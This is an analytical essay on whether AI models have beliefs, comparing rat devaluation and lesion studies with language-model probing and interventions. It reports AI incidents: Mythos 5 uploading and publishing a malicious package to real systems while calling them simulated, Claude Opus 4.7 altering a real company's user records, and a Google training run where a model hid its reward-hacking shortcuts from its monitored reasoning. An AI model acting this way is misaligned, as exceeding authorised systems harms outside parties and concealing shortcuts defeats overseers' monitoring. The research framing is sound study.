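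Mythos 5's statements also changed in ways that the evidence can't explain. Soon after it decided to upload the package, it acknowledged possible effects on the real world in up to 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions. Over a thousand actions later, when it published the package, it had seen far more evidence that the internet was real, but it almost never acknowledged such effects. Separate copies of the model, looking at each piece of evidence on its own, judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, while the model clearly described about 1% of them that way during the incident.

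Perhaps the model's commitment to the plan shaped what it said about the world, just as lying for a dollar may have changed what Festinger and Carlsmith's participants thought of turning knobs. If so, the model might still have sincerely believed in the simulation, since biased reasoning can produce sincere beliefs. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but its answers were inconsistent. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. At one point it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 2% or less when a researcher asked why it was going ahead anyway.

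A reminder of the rules had a similarly unstable effect. Someone who accepts a rule doesn't usually need to hear it again after three steps, but the model often did. It stopped 90% of the time when the researchers reminded it to touch only the systems named in its task immediately before its next action, and only 40% of the time when three more of its own turns came in between, even though it could still read the reminder.

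### Which belief was doing the work?

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company when it came across a real one with nearly the same name, and it downloaded and changed the real company's user records. Unlike Mythos 5, it wrote openly that the site was real. When researchers questioned it, 89% of its answers said that the company was real, but 75% also said that it had permission to access the system.

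Anthropic tried to change each of these supposed beliefs separately. In the unedited session, the model went on to interact with the real site in about 69% of continuations, including those where it only read pages. With a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, the rate was about 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those continuations the model only read pages. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

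This resembles the experiments in which rats stopped performing the action that earned a spoiled food but kept performing the other. Evidence about permission changed the model's behaviour a lot, while more evidence that the company was real made no difference, as one would expect if the model already accepted that it was real. So the model's belief that it had permission is more likely to have guided its actions than any belief about a simulation.

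But the model may simply have learned to stop when it reads a prohibition, without having any belief about permission beforehand. This simpler explanation could also account for the agent that stopped using database A. In the original session, the model's reasoning hardly ever mentioned authorisation, and when researchers asked who had authorised it to attack a real company, it conceded every time that nobody had. It might have worked out its "yes" only when asked. To test this explanation, researchers could add evidence about permission that doesn't sound like a prohibition, such as an email showing that the real company had never heard of the exercise.

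In a third incident, an unreleased research model eventually recognised that the company it was attacking was real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the session from that moment, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, and never did when they wrote that the internet was simulated. Changing the model's written reasoning can therefore change what it does. The added sentence may have changed what the model took to be true, or a decision to stop may just be the natural continuation after a statement that the target is real.

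Later models did better, but it is hard to know what they believed. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result doesn't show how they would treat a real system.

### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

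Training can also make what a model writes differ from what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any production model, in which the model sometimes earned a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The score depended on the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions, so the model could raise its score by no longer writing about the shortcuts.

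*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a model trained with pressure on its reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout.

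Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them. By the end it would take 126 and mention about 80 of them, down from 89 at the start. The number it didn't mention would rise from 11 to about 46. Most of the fall in shortcut-related words would then come from the model writing less about each shortcut, or using other words for it.

This model's solutions show that it had kept whatever it needed to take shortcuts, although its reasoning alone would have suggested that it was losing interest in them or forgetting that they worked. It may not have believed that a shortcut would fool the grader, because rewards could have strengthened a habit of writing such solutions, as food strengthens an animal's habit of pressing a lever. To distinguish belief from habit, researchers could tell the model that the grader now checks for one particular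 shortcut. If the model believes that shortcuts work because the grader misses them, it should drop that one and keep using the others.

In both companies' cases, the model's written reasoning was a poor record of what controlled its actions. Mythos 5 changed what it wrote about its surroundings in response to evidence, but kept acting the same way. After training, Google's model wrote differently about its shortcuts while taking them at least as often as before.

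### Keeping a conclusion that one has rejected

Agolli argues that when a model's words and actions conflict, it can be a mistake to conclude that something has gone wrong and that the actions should change to match the words. The argument concerns *epistemic akrasia*, which means believing something while also believing that one isn't justified in believing it. In ordinary weakness of will, by contrast, someone acts against their own judgement about what to do.

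In Agolli's example, an agent studies some software and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit it. A reliable reviewer then warns that investigations like this one are usually flawed, without identifying a specific error. The part of the agent that assesses the agent's work accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion.

Suppose this happens with 1,000 conclusions and the warning is correct for 900 of them. An agent gains one point for each conclusion it keeps that came from sound reasoning, loses one for each it keeps that came from faulty reasoning, and gets nothing for those it drops. Dropping everything scores 0, and keeping everything scores 100 − 900 = −800. Suppose the agent also has an inner signal, which is present for 95% of the soundly reasoned conclusions and 5% of the others. If it keeps only conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 soundly reasoned ones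 and 45 others, and scores 50.

The part that assesses the agent's work can't use this signal, but it has its own separate check. In Agolli's example, it judges 920 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly. However, it disagrees with the agent's decision to keep a conclusion in 101 cases, and the agent is right in 57 of them. Letting the self-assessment overrule the agent in those 101 cases would lower the score from 50 to 37. The agent does better to keep these conclusions and have someone check them before it reports them.

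If a real agent worked like this, its statement that a conclusion was unjustified would be poor evidence that it did not believe the conclusion. Its refusal to use the software would be better evidence. But an agent can also keep a conclusion because it has overlooked a mistake that its self-assessment caught, and the two conflicts look alike from the outside. Rewarding the agent for agreeing with itself could make its self-assessment less informative, since it might learn to approve whatever conclusions it keeps, much as Google's model learned to write less about its shortcuts.

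Researchers could look for what psychologists call a double dissociation, in which one change affects which conclusions the agent keeps but not its verdicts on them, and another does the reverse. Finding both effects would suggest that the agent's choices and its statements about itself draw on different information. Researchers would also have to check that the information behind its choices distinguishes sound reasoning from unsound among conclusions that have received a credible warning. Agolli acknowledges that existing studies measure whether a model's answers are correct, not whether its reasoning was sound, and that they don't establish that any current system works in this way.

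## Does looking inside the animal or the model settle the question?

Psychologists found a double dissociation in rats long before anyone proposed looking for one in AI agents. It involves two neighbouring parts of the striatum, a brain structure that helps select actions. Damage to the inner part makes a rat's lever pressing habitual, while damage to the outer part keeps it goal-directed.

### What brain damage shows about a habit

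Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, trained rats to press a lever for sugar on an interval schedule, which tends to produce habits. Some rats had damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the striatum, while controls had a sham operation that left it intact. The researchers then used illness to put some rats in each group off the sugar. In the extinction test, the controls that had been put off the sugar pressed as much as those that still liked it, but the rats with the damage pressed less if they had been put off it. The aversion was about equally strong in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference.

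Damage to the inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, has the opposite effect, making rats fail the test in conditions where healthy rats pass. Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016), in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, review experiments in which rats ate their fill of one of two foods. Healthy rats then favoured the lever for the other food, while rats with this damage pressed both levers equally.

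In these experiments, brain damage made rats more or less sensitive to the food's value, depending on where the damage was. This is hard to explain if rats have a single mechanism that slowly becomes less sensitive to that value, as one could have supposed before the experiments.

Brain experiments can also show that a rat has information it isn't using. In 2003, Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross gave rats so much training that devaluation no longer affected their lever pressing. When they temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex, a small area at the front of the brain, the rats' pressing became sensitive to devaluation again. The rats had no chance to relearn what the lever delivered, so they must have kept that information while pressing out of habit, even though an ordinary devaluation test would not have revealed it. Yin's rats don't show that information is kept in this way,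 because their brain damage came before training and may have stopped the habit from forming.

Mannella and colleagues compare the effects of damage to several other areas:

| Damaged area | Damage before training | Damage after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basolateral amygdala, insular cortex or core of the nucleus accumbens | Rat fails the test | Rat fails the test |
| Prelimbic cortex | Rat fails the test | Rat passes |
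| Hippocampus or orbitofrontal cortex | Rat passes | Rat passes |

The prelimbic cortex seems to help rats learn what they need for the test, but they can pass without it once they have learned. The other failures are harder to interpret, because a rat might have lost the information about which lever gives which food, or it might be unable to register that it has had enough of one food. Switching off the basolateral amygdala while rats eat their fill makes them fail, but switching it off afterwards doesn't. So this area probably updates the food's value to the rat, which is part of the rat's desire, not its belief about the lever.

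None of this shows what form the belief takes. In a computer model by Mannella and colleagues, the sight of a lever calls up the food associated with it, and the food's current value helps to select a goal and then an action. The model reproduces several of the lesion results. But a rat that only associates each lever with a food might not have stored that *pressing* produces the food. The best evidence against that possibility is still behavioural and comes from the rats that pushed a single rod in two directions for two foods.

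### Cells that fire for a place

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. An experimenter who records enough of these place cells can work out where the rat is without looking at it. This shows that the hippocampus carries information about location, but not that the rat uses it, because an experimenter can also extract information that the rat never uses.

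Replay comes closer to representation. When a rat pauses or sleeps, its place cells often fire in rapid sequence, in the order they would if it were running along a path. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded such sequences in rats that kept returning to a food site in an open arena. Before a rat set off, the sequences tended to lead from its current position to the food, even when it had not made that journey before. The cells fired for places where the rat was not, as one would expect if their activity stood in for those places.

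To find out whether animals use this activity, researchers have to change it. In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate a few place cells in mice moving through a virtual corridor. When they activated cells for the rewarded spot, the mice tended to lick for the reward even though they were somewhere else. The activity therefore guided the mice's behaviour and could misrepresent their location.

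It is less clear what the activity represents. Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2017 that place cells encode a successor representation, which is a forecast of where the animal usually goes next rather than a neutral map. An animal could use replay to compare routes before choosing, or to update stored values so that it doesn't need to compare routes later. To find out whether an animal's hippocampus supports planning, researchers would still have to block a path and see which way the animal goes.

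### Belief-like states in a network that learns only about reward

Researchers can inspect an artificial network much more thoroughly than a brain. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023), Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues studied networks like those Qian's team later trained to predict water from smells. In their field, a "belief" is a set of probabilities, one for each possible state of the world.

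In one task, a reward follows a smell after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds on 90% of trials, and no reward comes on the other 10%. By the time half the rewards have arrived, 45 out of 100 trials have been rewarded, 45 will be rewarded later and 10 never will be. If a trial has had no reward by then, the chance that one is still coming is therefore 45/55, or about 82%. If none has come after 2.8 seconds, the chance is zero.

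Hennig and colleagues trained networks of 50 units to predict future reward, using a model-free update rule. The training neither supplied the probabilities of the task's 25 possible conditions nor rewarded the networks for calculating them. The researchers then looked for a weighted combination of the units' activity that matched the correct probabilities. In two versions of the task, the best combination accounted for 61% and 67% of the variation in the probabilities, compared with 38% and 41% before training. The networks had to output only one number, the expected reward, but their activity had come to carry much more information about the 25 conditions.

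So procedural training can produce something that looks representational, but it doesn't have to. Networks with only two units predicted reward about as well as larger ones, but researchers could recover much less of the probabilities from them. Anyone who saw only the predictions would have had no reason to think the small and large networks differed.

Another result from Hennig and colleagues is a reason for caution when reading information off a network. They set up networks with random internal connections that never changed, and trained only the final step that turns activity into a prediction. With the right starting settings, they could recover the probabilities from these networks too, because the activity contained traces of recent smells and rewards.

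The trained networks differed from the random ones in how their activity changed over time. A reward may arrive up to 14 time steps after a smell, while the next smell comes at least 10 steps after a reward. A network that tracks the task should therefore take longer to settle after a smell than after a reward. All the trained networks did, but the best of the random networks took about 200 steps to settle after either.

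The belief-like states concern whether a reward is still coming, not what an action leads to, so they are not the belief at issue in the rat. Hennig and colleagues suggest that such probabilities are useful because an animal can use the same ones to find water when thirsty and food when hungry. If so, the difference between the large and small networks should appear in their behaviour once they have to pursue something new.

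### Training a probe

To read information off a language model, researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain how researchers build one for truth. They give the model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and record the activity at one of its layers, the successive stages of its processing. They label each recording true or false. The probe receives the recordings and the labels, but never the sentences. A linear probe multiplies each number in a recording by a weight and adds up the results:

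score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the recorded numbers, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until true sentences tend to score above zero and false ones below. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers call it a truth direction if sentences further along it are more likely to be true. They then test the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on.

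*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such probe, which classified 94% of test statements correctly from activity at layer 12 of the model Llama-3-8B. In later layers, the information either disappears or takes a form that a linear probe can't detect. When the model gives a wrong answer, it may therefore have encoded the right one earlier.

The type of probe can strongly affect what researchers find. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from the model's activity. A linear probe was right only 32% of the time, but a more flexible probe, which can give some parts of the text more weight than others, was right 88% of the time. Flexible probes may learn to solve the task themselves, so the researchers also trained one on random labels. It was right only 28% of the time, which suggests that the information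 came from the model. If they had tried only the linear probe, they might have concluded that the information wasn't there.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a probe, no matter how accurate, can't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Researchers have to intervene on the model's internal states to show that.

### Changing the board inside an Othello player

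The best-known intervention involves a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a grid and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The network received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict which move might come next. Even so, its predictions were nearly always legal moves, and the researchers could use probes to read off which squares were empty and which colour occupied the others.

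Li's team then changed the network's activity so that the probe read a black disc on a square where it had read a white one. That change can make some moves legal and others illegal. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board, so the network can't have memorised what to do in such positions. It must have been using its record of the board to work out which moves were legal, and after the intervention that record no longer matched the game.

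The Othello network also shows that researchers' categories can mislead them about how a model represents information. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly, so Li's team used more complex ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work well when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead. The network predicts both players' moves, so a black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next.

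### Four standards for a belief

A record of an Othello board is a modest thing to have. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what an internal state of a language model would need in order to play the role of belief more generally. They propose four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
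- Coherence: it treats a claim and its denial as opposites, and gives the same verdict on sentences that mean the same thing.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

A probe built by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell was accurate but did badly on coherence. It classified more than 80% of a set of common facts correctly, but the set contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probe on some other negated sentences.

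Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, which Friedman and Duede describe, suggests a reason. They found two relevant directions in the models' activity. One separates true from false sentences in general, while the other reverses when a sentence contains "not". Suppose a probe simply adds the two together:

| Sentence | General direction | Direction that reverses | Probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
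| Paris is the capital of France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Rome is not the capital of France | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If the researchers train the probe only on sentences without "not", it appears perfectly accurate. But it does no better than chance on negated sentences, even though the model distinguishes the true ones from the false ones. A failure of coherence can therefore come from the probe rather than the model.

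Coherence alone is also too easy to satisfy. Many states that don't track truth would treat a claim and its denial as opposites, including one that tracked what most Westerners believe.

Use is the hardest standard to test. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and shifted its activity along a direction that might represent truth, to see whether its answers changed. But the shift may only have made the model more likely to write "false". Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more convincing test, in which someone going out in the rain asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher shifts the model's activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the state has affected a decision about something other than whether a statement is true.

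Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four standards. They trained linear probes on the main stream of activity through a model and on single attention heads, which move information between words. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activity along the probes' truth directions reliably changed their behaviour. Coherence was only moderate. The truth directions were consistent across subjects when the probes' training data covered varied subjects.

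This is the best evidence so far that one kind of state in a language model comes close to meeting all four standards. Moderate coherence doesn't count heavily against the state, because people's beliefs aren't fully coherent either. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some philosophical accounts. One is a minimal version of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

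### Reading a planted fact

Researchers have also used probes on false claims that they planted themselves. Slocum and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents containing such claims, and the models' internal activity for them was often similar to that for facts the models had already learned. The activity still differed for claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. This fits the models' less reliable behaviour on the most absurd claims.

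But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than its truth. Training a model on documents that state a claim makes that claim more likely as text, so a probe that tracks likelihood would change its output even if the model had only learned that people write such things.

Popular myths would help to separate the two explanations. Many people write that humans use only 10% of their brains, and a capable model can explain why this is wrong. If a probe classifies myths like this as false and the planted claim as true, it probably isn't just detecting how common a statement is. Some evidence already suggests that models represent these properties separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* also trained a probe to distinguish what people in a past era believed from other falsehoods.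 The direction it found was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so moving along one changes the position along the other very little.

### Does an inner state get its meaning from behaviour?

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can show what a model believes, however accurate the probes become. They object mainly that probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A hiker who thinks the ice on a lake is probably thick may still treat it as thin, because a mistake could be fatal. The same hiker would bet a pound that the ice is thick.

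An accepted claim can guide what an agent does, hold across several topics and fit with the agent's other assumptions, so it could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what the agent does.

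This is a good objection to relying on a single probe reading, but internal evidence could still be useful. Researchers could take readings while varying the evidence and the stakes. If a reading changed when only the stakes were raised, it would look more like acceptance. Researchers would still need to know what counts as raising the stakes for a model, and they could learn that only from its behaviour.

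Friedman and Duede also argue that the same internal finding can support opposite conclusions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, its internal activity shows signs of the last word before it writes the line. Suppose that activity points to "hat", but the alternative "cat" still influences how the model builds the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this influence as a sign that the model isn't committed to "hat" as a person with an intention would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan in a way that keeps a second option open. Measuring the activity for each word in more detail wouldn't settle this, but seeing what the model does when "hat" stops being a suitable ending would help.

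They support their general claim with a parallel from neuroscience. In 2017 John Krakauer and colleagues criticised neuroscientists for studying circuits without first studying behaviour, and compared this to trying to discover flight by examining an ostrich feather. One of their examples is a fish that finds things in the dark by sensing distortions in its own electric field. Researchers had mapped how the fish responds to electrical signals that cover its whole body. They realised only after watching it hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey affects a small patch of skin. They then applied signals to small patches and found a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

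Research on rats also started with a behavioural test. Nobody could have discovered by examining the tissue that the dorsomedial striatum supports goal-directed action. Researchers needed the devaluation test before they could ask what damage to this region had changed.

Findings about a model's internals can also be hard to reproduce fully. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes an attempt to reproduce a study of how a model internally tracks the statistics of a list of numbers. The attempt reproduced the main pattern, but some effects were smaller than published, even with the original researchers' code.

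*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes that many probes need category labels from researchers, which makes it harder to treat a probe's output as the model's own belief. Richens and colleagues compare probing with their procedure for working out an agent's world model from its choices, since both methods show that an agent has a world model by recovering it. Their procedure needs no labels, but it requires knowing the agent's goals.

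Researchers can't fully escape this problem by intervening on a model's activity, and they risk arguing in a circle. The argument is circular if they call a direction "truth" because moving the activity along it changes the model's answers as a change of belief would, and then cite those changes as evidence that the model has beliefs. To avoid this, they can fix the direction using one set of tasks and predict its effects on very different ones, such as deciding whether to take an umbrella. They should also push the activity equally far in random directions, because damaging a network in any way may change what it does. Even then, they need some idea of how a believer would behave to decide which changes count as evidence of belief.

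Friedman and Duede propose instead to study how models behave in many conversations with different instructions, tools and histories. They favour severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. In one study they cite, models read or discussed material about questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics. This changed both their stated views and their choices, such as which kind of utensils to order. Friedman and Duede think this approach can guide how people use models without deciding whether the models have beliefs. They may be right, but that question would remain unanswered.

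### What behaviour would miss

Herrmann and Levinstein's case for looking inside a language model starts from how little its behaviour revealed in 2024. Models then produced only text, had no clear preferences, and couldn't collect winnings from a bet. This part of their argument has weakened, because models now carry out long tasks with real tools. Asking models directly about their beliefs has also become more informative. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs predict its decisions in screening patients for kidney disease, playing the bluffing game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. The probabilities that models stated were fairly good measures of belief, especially for the most capable models.

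A better reason to look inside is that models can learn to produce whatever behaviour their developers reward. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and gives respectable reasons for its recommendations while relying on race or gender. If developers reward it for giving respectable reasons, it will give more of them whether or not it stops discriminating. Google's model shows that this is a real danger, because it wrote less about its shortcuts without taking fewer of them. Careful experiments on behaviour could still catch such a model, for example by changing only the applicant's name, but the experimenters have to suspect the right bias first.

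In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) sets researchers the more ambitious challenge of building a thought-logging system. It would use facts about a model's computations to list what the model believes, wants and so on as it runs. It might also record the model's reasons and the mechanisms behind each state. We can identify people's thoughts only piecemeal, mostly from behaviour and occasionally from known links between brain states and thoughts. With a working log, researchers could find a belief that they had not thought to test for.

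Researchers building such a system would have to check its entries, perhaps starting with cases where a model's statements, actions and responses to evidence all agree. If the log proved reliable there, they could use it where behaviour is ambiguous or the model has a reason to hide something. Scientists trust thermometers at temperatures nobody can feel for much the same reason.

A log of a model's beliefs would not be enough to detect lies. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that lying requires an intention to deceive as well as a belief, and that it is controversial whether even the most advanced models have either. If a probe shows that a model registered the truth before it wrote something false, the model may have lied, but it may also have been playing a character or lost the information before it produced its answer.

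The Mythos 5 incident, in which signs of a real system changed what the model wrote but not what it did, would be a good case for combining behavioural and internal evidence. Researchers could train a probe on sessions in which it is obvious whether the target is real, then take a reading just before the model uploads the malicious package. If the probe reads "simulated" even in continuations where the model writes that the target looks real, they could shift the model's internal activity towards "real". If the model then stops, the state the probe detected was helping to keep it going, which editing the evidence shown to the model could not establish.

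If the model carries on, the researchers have to test its behaviour again. They could offer it an equally easy way to finish the task without touching an outside system. If it takes this harmless route only when the probe reads "real", it cares about the difference, though perhaps not enough to give up the task. If it shows no preference, either it doesn't care or the probe was detecting something else.
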